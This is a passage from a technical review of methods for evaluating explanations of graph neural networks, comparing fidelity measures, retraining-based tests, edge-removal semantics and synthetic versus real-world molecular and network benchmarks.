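Removing edges can produce a graph unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the model's output. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. A common measure, Fid−, tests whether the prediction stays the same when the model receives only the explanation. Its companion, Fid+, deletes the explanation and keeps the rest. In MUTAG, the expected explanation is a nitro group, which has only two edges, so computing Fid− means applying a model trained on whole molecules to a two-edge fragment.

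Distribution shift can make these measures badly misleading. *GInX-Eval* found that random edges received the highest faithfulness score of the methods it compared on BA-2Motifs. On a graph version of handwritten digits, the inverted mask scored highest, even though it ranks the planted edges last. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* adds that these measures can favour redundant explanations. This is expected for Fid−, because keeping more edges makes it easier to preserve the prediction.

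*GInX-Eval* deals with the shift by retraining. It removes the top 10% of each explanation's edges from all training and test graphs, fine-tunes the model on the reduced training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. It then repeats this with larger shares. The score for a share $t$ is

$$\text{GInX}(t)=1-\text{accuracy}(t)$$

A high score means that the missing edges held information the model could not recover elsewhere. This procedure was tested on graphs containing either houses or grids. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when the inverted mask was used to remove irrelevant edges first. With fine-tuning, accuracy stayed high in that case but dropped sharply once the planted edges were removed.

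Under this test, Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods removed less useful information than random choice did on most datasets, while GNNExplainer was among the better methods. This contradicts the ranking that Borile and colleagues found, but *GInX-Eval* tests a different task, explaining the labels of whole graphs. On every dataset with a known answer except Benzene, removing random edges also hurt accuracy about as much as removing the ground-truth edges, so the test is a poor basis for rejecting an explainer.

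Retraining also makes the test measure how much information the remaining graph holds, which can differ from what the original model relied on. Suppose a graph contains two motifs, either of which reveals the label, and the original model used only the first. An explainer that correctly marks the first motif will get a low score, because the fine-tuned model can learn to use the second.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) raise another objection in *F-Fidelity*: the pattern of missing parts can itself reveal the label. If an explainer always cuts a house out of one class and a grid out of the other, a retrained model can learn to identify the class from the shape of the gap. Accuracy then stays high, which makes a good explainer look bad. They criticize ROAR, the image-recognition method on which *GInX-Eval* builds, but the same leak is possible in *GInX-Eval* because it also retrains on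 graphs whose missing edges the explainer chose.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Testing 12 explainers at nine levels of removal, as in *GInX-Eval*, requires 108 rounds of fine-tuning per model and dataset. *GInX-Eval* recommends the procedure for validating other metrics, not for routine use. Link prediction would add a complication because all the test links share one graph, so deleting the edges that matter for one link would change the evidence for its neighbours.

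The 2023 paper on robust fidelity avoids retraining by deleting a random share $\alpha$ of the explanation many times and averaging the results. Setting $\alpha=1$ deletes the whole explanation and gives the ordinary Fid+. The reduced graphs stay closer to the training data, but even a small deletion may distort a fragile model's predictions, and a share of a large explanation can still be a large deletion.

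*F-Fidelity* addresses both problems. It fine-tunes the model once on inputs with random parts removed, up to a share $\beta$ of each input, and never removes more than that share during the test. Suppose a graph has 200 edges and an explanation marks 40 of them. With $\alpha=0.8$, the test would delete 32 of the marked edges, but $\beta=0.1$ limits it to 20. Because the masks in fine-tuning are random, no explainer can leak the label through them, and the same fine-tuned model can be used to test every explainer.

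Zheng and colleagues validated the method by corrupting an explainer's output by increasing amounts, which gave them a series of explainers whose correct ranking they knew. *F-Fidelity* recovered this ranking better than earlier measures did on images, time series and text. But it tests the fine-tuned copy, which may not rely on the same edges as the original model.

### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

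Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, point out that "removing an edge" in a GNN can mean either deleting the edge from the graph, so that the model recomputes every quantity that depends on the number of neighbours, or keeping the edge but setting its message to zero.

Take a node that averages the messages of three neighbours, and let the messages be 3, 6 and 9. The average is 6. Now remove the edges that carry 3 and 6:

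| Type of layer | All three edges | Two edges deleted | Two messages silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Sum | 18 | 9 | 9 |

The surviving message has a weight of 1 after deletion but keeps its old weight of 1/3 after silencing. The same two edges therefore seem to have lowered the node's value when we measure by deletion and raised it when we measure by silencing.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two kinds of removal always agree if, in every layer, adding a zero message leaves the pooled result unchanged and the weight of each surviving message does not depend on which other edges exist. A GIN with plain sums meets both conditions, but a GCN does not, because it scales messages by the number of neighbours. Neither does GATv2, which divides a fixed amount of attention among the neighbours.

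They then built two versions of Integrated Gradients, one based on deletion and one on silencing, and evaluated each version's ranking under both kinds of removal. The GIN results agreed to within rounding error on all nine datasets. For GCN and GATv2, the relative scores of the two rankings depended on the kind of removal in 10 of 11 dataset-model combinations. In nine of them, each ranking did better under the kind of removal it was built on. With a GCN on BACE, a set of drug-like molecules, the deletion-based ranking led by 0.48 under deletion and the silencing-based one by 0.35 under silencing.

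The count was 10 of 11 when the test used the model's raw class score and nine of 11 when it used the margin over the other classes. All the experiments concern labels of whole graphs, and Di Mauro and colleagues do not claim that either deletion or silencing is the right kind of removal. Someone asking what would happen if two people had never met needs deletion, but someone tracing how information flows inside the model may prefer silencing.

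Borile and colleagues do not specify how they removed edges in their 2023 comparison of encoders. Deleting an edge and silencing its message have the same effect in a GIN with plain sums, but their effects could differ greatly in the VGAE. In the example of a paper and four identical neighbours, deletion leaves the VGAE's averaged vector at $x$, but silencing one message reduces it to $0.8x$ and lowers the inner product by 20%, as in the GIN. Part of the contrast between the two encoders could therefore come from the method of removal.

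### Unfaithful explanations that pass

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, tested the measures themselves on explanations they knew to be wrong. They used self-explainable GNNs, in which an extractor selects a subgraph as the explanation and a classifier predicts the label from that subgraph.

In one example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the label depends on which colour is more common. Each graph also contains one green and one violet node, both without edges. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node if red is at least as common and the violet node otherwise. The classifier then needs only the selected node's colour to predict the label. Every prediction is correct, but the explanation is a node that appears in every graph and does not affect the label.

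Azzolin and colleagues trained three kinds of self-explainable GNN to behave like this on four datasets, with little or no loss of accuracy in most cases. They then counted how many of the false explanations each measure rejected, allowing it up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. These are the percentages for one of the models, GSAT:

| Dataset | Fid− | Fid+ | Robust Fid− | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
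| Red and blue nodes | 12 | 15 | 11 | 49 |
| Handwritten digits | 65 | 38 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21 | 5 | 70 | 94 |
| Film reviews | 51 | 19 | 14 | 62 |

Robust Fid−, the gentler measure that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, deletes edges, so it is unlikely to expose a model that only counts nodes. Ordinary Fid− can fail because, when the model receives only the green node, its input has no more blue nodes than red ones, so it selects the green node again and repeats its prediction.

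EST is Azzolin and colleagues' own measure. It keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the original graph and records the largest change in the output. Keeping the green node and adding back most of the blue nodes but few of the red ones flips the prediction, which shows that the explanation is misleading. EST may also reject faithful explanations when an altered graph is too unusual for the model, and it cannot detect an explanation that contains the real evidence along with irrelevant parts.

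False explanations also arose in ordinary training when the settings encouraged small explanations. One model recognized handwritten digits with 87% accuracy while highlighting background pixels. EST rejected nearly all of the model's explanations, and Fid− rejected 69%.

The four explainers in the 2023 study work on an already trained model, so they cannot encode information for it in this way. Even for these explainers, though, a test that alters only edges cannot reveal that the model depends on its node features. Borile and colleagues reduce the risk of missing this dependence by scoring features separately.

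### A benchmark for working models

In their 2026 framework, Nerini and colleagues reject planted motifs as a standard because a model may not have learned the patterns people expected. Planted answers also don't help a bank that has to explain predictions on its own transaction data.

The framework has four measures. Pertinence, described earlier, compares the explainer's deletion order with random ones, which score about 0.5. Effective compactness counts the changes needed to flip the prediction, up to a limit of 100. Stability compares repeated explanations of the same prediction, and the fourth measure is running time. The framework replaces feature values with those from a typical example of another class instead of setting them to zero, which keeps each individual value realistic.

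Nerini and colleagues tested eight explainers on ten tasks (one node task and one link task on each of five datasets). They used GCNs and graph attention networks and generated about two million explanations. The table gives averages for link classification.

| Explainer | Feature pertinence | Edge pertinence | Edges removed to flip the prediction | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.87 | 0.83 | 51 | 0.02 |
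| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.84 | 49 | 0.73 |
| Deconvolution | 0.56 | 0.81 | 51 | 0.02 |
| LRP | 0.60 | 0.58 | 64 | 0.03 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.76 | 0.54 | 63 | 1.75 |
| GraphMask | 0.31 | 0.31 | 83 | 12.43 |

Input×Gradient multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. Nerini and colleagues recommend it as the default because it performs about as well as Integrated Gradients in a small fraction of the time. They advise against GraphMask, a method that learns which messages are unnecessary to a model. GNNExplainer and GraphMask were the only two methods that gave different explanations when run twice on the same input.

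Even with the best edge rankings, about 50 edges on average had to be removed to flip a link prediction, which is a lot for a person to inspect. A pertinence below 0.5 doesn't always mean a ranking is worse than random, because the measure counts ties as failures. Two of the five datasets, including BA-Shapes, are synthetic, but the framework does not use the houses planted in BA-Shapes as ground truth.

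The edge measures have the weaknesses of other deletion tests. The framework deletes edges outright, without retraining or fine-tuning, and both of its architectures are of the kind for which deletion and silencing give different results. PyTorch Geometric's version of GNNExplainer, however, learns its mask by scaling messages, according to Di Mauro and colleagues. This mismatch could have lowered GNNExplainer's pertinence, but it could also have raised it. When Di Mauro and colleagues evaluated fixed GNNExplainer rankings both ways, five of 11 combinations scored clearly higher under silencing and two scored clearly higher under deletion.

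### Explanations as guides for training

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a test that doesn't remove anything. If an explanation marks the true causes of a label, a new model that concentrates on those parts should cope better with unfamiliar graphs. They train a GNN with a penalty for responding to nodes that the explanation leaves out, then test it on data that differ from the training set, such as heavier molecules. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the relative gain over a GNN trained without guidance:

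$$\text{EGS}=\frac{P_{\text{guided}}-P_{\text{plain}}}{P_{\text{plain}}}\times100\%$$

where $P$ is balanced accuracy on the unfamiliar data. If guidance raises accuracy from 70% to 74%, the score is 5.7%.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models on two synthetic and two molecular datasets. In their main results, with a graph attention network, guidance from ground-truth masks helped on every split, by 0.01% to 10.58%. Most of the eight explainers also helped on MUTAG, though less than the ground truth. On synthetic graphs with planted triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero.

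Those zeros mainly come from a step between running the explainer and training the guided model. Zhang and colleagues reduce each explainer's output to the connected pattern it marks most often, which must have at least three nodes for synthetic graphs, and then mark every occurrence of that pattern. The pattern was often a path of three nodes, which occurs nearly everywhere. Every node then counted as important, so the penalty had nothing to act on and the guided model was the same as the plain one.

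The gains from ground-truth masks are also less conclusive than they look, because Zhang and colleagues divide each dataset into four parts and report the highest of the three available scores for each part. If guidance had no effect and the errors were independent and symmetric around zero, the highest score would still be positive seven times out of eight.

The score is true to the data, since explanations score well when they identify the causes of the label. If a model had learned to recognize mutagenic molecules by an accidental feature of the training set, an explainer that revealed that feature would lead the new model to the same mistake and score badly.

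## How far synthetic results carry over to real graphs

Borile and colleagues ranked Integrated Gradients first on both synthetic and real graphs, which suggests that the synthetic results carry over. But "carry over" could mean that the explainers keep the same ranking, the same accuracy, or the same kinds of error.

To compare rankings, a study needs the same explainers, the same type of model and the same measure on both kinds of graph. It also needs many datasets, because two unrelated rankings of four explainers agree on the winner one time in four. To compare accuracy, it needs real graphs with a known answer and masks that cover a similar share of the edges. Kinds of error can carry over even if neither the ranking nor the accuracy does. An explainer that overlooks redundant edges in an SBM graph might also overlook them in a social network. Checking this also requires a known answer,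 which Nerini and colleagues had on real citation networks only because they set the model's weights by hand.

The 2023 study cannot show how far synthetic results carry over to real graphs, because it used sensitivity and specificity on the SBM and WS graphs but area scores on the citation and drug networks. A difference in results could therefore come from the graphs or from the measures. Area scores need no mask, so computing them on the synthetic graphs too would at least make the rankings comparable.

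### A ranking that reverses

*GraphFramEx* used the same measure on synthetic and real graphs. It compared 12 methods, including random scores and two other simple baselines, on ten real graphs and five synthetic datasets with planted motifs. The real graphs included citation networks and networks of Wikipedia and Facebook pages. The task was to classify nodes, usually with a GCN. In the main comparison, explanations on the real graphs had ten edges.

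The measure, called the characterization score, combines Fid+ and Fid−, each counted here as the share of predictions that change. With equal weights, the score is

$$\text{charact}=\frac{2\,\text{Fid}^+\,(1-\text{Fid}^-)}{\text{Fid}^+ + (1-\text{Fid}^-)}$$

If explanations alone preserve 90% of the predictions but removing them changes only 20%, the score is 0.33. On the real graphs, most explainers gave explanations that were sufficient but not necessary in this way.

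The baseline that performed best on the synthetic data was a version of PageRank whose random walk keeps returning to the node being explained. It favours nearby edges, and the planted motif is always nearby. On the real graphs, it failed to find the important edges. Saliency, which uses the plain gradient with respect to the node features, scored highest on those graphs, although its accuracy was among the lowest on every synthetic dataset.

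This is direct evidence against the transfer of rankings, but the synthetic and real datasets also differ in their node features. Every node in the synthetic graphs has the same constant features, whereas the real graphs have between 500 and 4,714 features per node. A method that relies on feature gradients therefore has much more feature information to use on the real graphs.

The models were also weak on several real graphs. Accuracy averaged 61% and was only 29% on a five-class network of film actors. *GraphFramEx* found that Saliency was the only method that could explain wrong predictions, and warned that including these predictions favours gradient methods.

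The ranking changed again on an eBay graph of 289,000 nodes, where GNNExplainer was by far the best method for explaining correctly detected fraud. *GraphFramEx* attributes this to GNNExplainer scoring edges and features separately, while Saliency and Integrated Gradients derived their edge scores from feature scores. If the best method can differ between two real datasets, a synthetic benchmark cannot predict the best method for real graphs in general.

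### Rankings also change between synthetic tasks

Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, tested eight GNN architectures on six synthetic datasets, four with graph labels and two with node labels. They did not use real graphs, but their results show how much rankings vary even on synthetic data alone.

When the task was to label whole graphs, GCN was the easiest architecture to explain and GIN the hardest, both by agreement with the planted answer and by fidelity to the model. When the task was to label nodes, explanations of GIN had the highest fidelity, and an architecture based on Chebyshev polynomials, which collects information from more distant nodes in each layer, was the hardest to explain. Explainers that score edges did better on graph labels, and those that score nodes did better on node labels. Longa and colleagues could not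 fully explain these differences, but they suggest that GCN may benefit because researchers developed most explainers on it.

In one synthetic dataset, each graph is a random graph with one or more stars attached, and its label depends on the number of stars. Given only the stars, every trained network predicted the class for three or four stars, even when there was just one. The networks had evidently used the rest of the graph as well, so the planted stars were not a complete explanation of their predictions.

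They also warn that the reason for a real prediction may not be a nearby subgraph. A customer may buy a product because it is popular, so the explanation is its number of buyers. A street may be congested because it is the only connection between two parts of a city, which depends on the whole road network. Motif benchmarks and the masks for SBM and WS graphs assume that a set of edges can express the reason.

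### Exact matches on molecules

*Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models* (Behnam and Wang, 2024) measured how often an explainer returned exactly the correct set of nodes on six synthetic datasets and two sets of real molecules. The label in one molecule set depends on whether the molecule contains a benzene ring, and in the other on whether it contains both fluoride and a carbonyl group. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

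| Explainer | Synthetic datasets | Benzene | Fluoride and carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.2–2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| GEM | 0.8–6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| RCExplainer | 0–100 | 0 | 0 |
| OrphicX | 1.4–43 | 3.4 | 5.5 |

GEM, RCExplainer and OrphicX all use ideas from the study of causality. RCExplainer scored perfectly on a Barabási–Albert graph with house motifs attached, but it scored zero on four other synthetic datasets. Its scores therefore vary across synthetic datasets by as much as any drop from synthetic to real data.

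Larger graphs also make exact matches less likely. Suppose an explainer classifies each node correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would get every node right in 28% of 12-node graphs, about the size of the graphs with houses, but in only 12% of 20-node graphs, about the size of the molecules.

GNNExplainer also did worse on real graphs by a more lenient measure. It found 72–77% of the correct nodes on the synthetic datasets, but 66% for benzene and 44% for fluoride and carbonyl. Behnam and Wang suggest that the ground truth for real graphs may be inaccurate. This is a concern for labels measured in experiments, such as whether a molecule causes mutations, but it is a weaker explanation here because the chemical groups define the labels.

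The paper's own method, CXGNN, matched the ground truth exactly on 44–100% of the synthetic graphs. Its reported 67% and 75% on the molecules use a looser criterion, which allows the explanation to omit up to 40% of the correct nodes. The paper describes the exact-match rate on the molecules only as "largely reduced (about 30%)", which could mean a rate of about 30% or a drop of about 30%. CXGNN's training also uses a label for each node, and on the synthetic graphs this label marks whether the node belongs to the motif. Its synthetic scores are therefore not comparable with those of explainers trained without this information.

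### Finding a rule in real molecules

Another approach is to keep real graphs but find a rule that fits their labels. *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli et al., 2025) does this with Weisfeiler–Leman colouring. Each node starts with a colour for its type, such as carbon or oxygen. In every round, it gets a new colour that encodes its surroundings one step further out.

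Two forms of propanol show how this works. Without hydrogen, 1-propanol is a chain of three carbons with an oxygen at the end, and 2-propanol has the oxygen on the middle carbon. These are the colours after one round:

| Atom | 1-propanol | 2-propanol |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon 1 | C next to C | C next to C |
| Carbon 2 | C next to C and C | C next to C, C and O |
| Carbon 3 | C next to C and O | C next to C |
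| Oxygen | O next to C | O next to C |

Suppose molecules like 1-propanol have label 1 and molecules like 2-propanol have label 0. The colour "C next to C and O" occurs only in the first group, so it can serve as the rule. The mask contains every atom within one step of an atom with that colour. In 1-propanol, these are carbon 2, carbon 3 and the oxygen. A colour from the second round would need a mask with a two-step radius.

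In a real dataset, hardly any colour separates the classes perfectly. Fontanesi and colleagues therefore look for colours that are much more common in one class than in the other, then discard every molecule that keeps the colour from separating the classes perfectly. They made 15 benchmarks of 901 to 5,872 molecules each from 11 molecular datasets, and provide the colours for more than 2,000 other benchmarks.

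The molecules and the patterns in them are real, but discarding the exceptions makes the link between pattern and label artificially perfect. The patterns may also have no chemical meaning. The method requires discrete node types and allows at most one pattern per class.

Message-passing GNNs with enough layers can in principle detect any such colour, so the rule is always learnable, but the network may learn a different rule. In the propanol example, "C next to C and C" also occurs only in 1-propanol, and "C next to C, C and O" only in 2-propanol. A network could classify every molecule correctly using either colour.

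Fontanesi and colleagues trained GINs on the 15 benchmarks and tested four explainers, using ROC AUC to measure agreement with the mask. Class activation mapping, which calculates each atom's contribution from the network's last layer, came first on 13 benchmarks. Integrated Gradients scored from 0.41 to 1.00 and GNNExplainer from 0.33 to 0.87. Neither was significantly better than random scores in a statistical comparison of average ranks.

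Saliency, the best method on the real graphs in *GraphFramEx*, scored below 0.5 in 16 of the 20 cases here. In one case it scored 0.02, so reversing its ranking would have given 0.98. The two studies reached different conclusions even though both used real data, but they also differ in task, architecture and measure.

Fontanesi and colleagues also calculated that they needed at least seven benchmarks to show, at the 1% significance level, that the explainers' ranking was not random. The number depends on how much the explainers differ, but it suggests that the 2023 study's two synthetic and three real graphs are too few to compare rankings.

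### Seven rules for 50,000 molecules

Proszewska and colleagues took 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds, and defined seven yes-or-no tasks for them. Three tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus and any halogen, respectively. Two are to detect larger patterns, namely indole, which consists of two fused rings, and any structure on the PAINS list, which covers structures that often cause false alarms in drug screening. The last two are to decide whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms.

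The table gives average scores for GINs. The score is the ROC AUC when the pattern is present, and the share of explanations without outliers when the answer contains no particular atoms or bonds, as described earlier for boron. The bond scores cover only the four tasks with patterns larger than one atom.

| Explainer | Atoms, pattern present | Atoms, no pattern | Bonds, pattern present | Bonds, no pattern |
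|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Deconvolution | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Methods that found the right atoms also tended to highlight atoms in molecules where none should be highlighted. Bonds were harder to identify, and GNNExplainer and Deconvolution barely exceeded the 0.5 expected from random scores. The main advantage of these two methods appeared only on molecules without the pattern, so a test that left those molecules out would have missed it.

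The labels follow strictly from the rules, and the molecules have the variety of real chemistry. But Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge they cannot guarantee that the networks use the intended patterns. They report in the text that the GIN has F1 scores above 98% on all tasks, but their table shows about 93% for PAINS and for large rings.

The GIN's F1 score for large rings is worse than it looks because only 5.5% of the molecules have one. A model that always predicted "no" would score about 92% if the F1 score is averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size. The GIN had therefore learned little about large rings, and an explainer cannot find a ring that the model doesn't use.

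The GIN scored 99.6% on counting rings, but it may have done so without locating any. In a connected molecule, the number of rings equals the number of bonds minus the number of atoms, plus one. A network that adds up information from all atoms can calculate this from the number of neighbours $d_v$ of each atom:

$$\text{rings}=1+\sum_v\Big(\frac{d_v}{2}-1\Big)$$

Atoms with two neighbours, which include most atoms in a simple ring, contribute nothing to the sum. Branch points contribute a positive amount, and chain ends contribute a negative amount. If the network counts this way, a correct explanation would highlight the branch points and chain ends, but the mask marks the atoms in the rings. This mismatch may partly explain why explainers did poorly on both ring tasks.

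### Links with several valid explanations

All of these benchmarks label nodes or whole graphs. Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue applied the approach to link prediction on knowledge graphs, whose edges represent facts such as "Anne is the parent of Paul". In a 2021 paper, they introduced FrenchRoyalty-200k, a dataset of family relationships in which a link can have several correct explanations, scored by users.

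Suppose a model predicts that Paul is a sibling of Marie. The graph contains three explanations: one edge that already lists Marie as a sibling of Paul, two edges that link them to the same mother, and two that link them to the same father. An explainer that returns the two edges to the mother has given a complete reason, but its sensitivity against a mask of all five edges is only 40%. If it only has to match one of the three explanations, it scores 100%.

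This is closer to Borile and colleagues' task than the molecular benchmarks are, and it deals with the redundancy that makes SBM masks hard to use. However, the rules of kinship are much stricter than the reasons for a friendship or a citation. User scores can show which explanation people find most convincing, but not which one the model used.

### Where SBM and WS graphs differ from real networks

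Real networks often have hubs, which SBM and WS graphs largely lack. In the SBM example, nodes have about 11 neighbours on average, with a standard deviation of 3. In a WS graph with $K=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 0.6.

A hub can add hundreds of unimportant edges to the computation graph. Precision should therefore be lower on networks with hubs, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

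Hubs also affect which edges matter. The form of GCN that Longa and colleagues use divides each message by √((s + 1)(r + 1)), where s and r are the sender's and receiver's numbers of neighbours. With one such layer, one-hot features and an inner product, a common neighbour with four neighbours adds about 80 times as much to the score as one with 400, but the triangle mask treats the two alike. This hardly matters on a WS graph, where all nodes have similar numbers of neighbours, but on a real network the mask would mark a nearly irrelevant edge as important.

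Links in real networks also have overlapping causes. Two researchers may work together because they share a department, a former supervisor or an interest. If the ground-truth mask contains only one of these reasons, an explainer loses specificity when it correctly finds another that the model also used. If the mask contains all of them, an explainer loses sensitivity when it correctly reports that the model relies on only one. These losses would be weak evidence of the explainer's quality.

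The VGAE results on Cora suggest that when node features are informative, any explainer that describes the model correctly should give edges lower scores. A ground-truth mask based on communities or triangles would then be wrong.

The total size of the network matters much less. PubMed has 19,717 papers, but if the evaluation counts only edges in the computation graph, making the network larger without changing its neighbourhoods should not affect the scores.

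Researchers could test these differences one at a time. They could use a degree-corrected SBM to add hubs, overlapping blocks to give a link several causes, and noisy features to control how reliably the features reveal the blocks. If the ranking of explainers stayed the same as each property approached its value in a real network, researchers would have better reason to expect the ranking to hold on that network. If the ranking changed, the experiment would show which property was responsible.

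### Choosing benchmarks that need their edges

In their 2026 study of B-cos networks, Groß and colleagues used the RINGS criteria to filter benchmarks. RINGS compares model performance on a dataset with performance on altered copies of it. A copy might keep the edges but remove the information in the node features, or keep the features but delete or randomize the edges. If performance stays the same without the original edges, the dataset is a poor test of edge explanations.

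Such a filter could have flagged the shortcut that one-hot features create in the SBM experiment. But passing the filter does not show that a particular trained network uses the edges in the mask; that has to be tested on the network itself.

Filtering also makes the benchmarks less representative of the data people use. In some real datasets, the features make most of the edges unnecessary, so a good explainer should give most edges low scores. Benchmarks that all depend on their edges cannot test whether it does.
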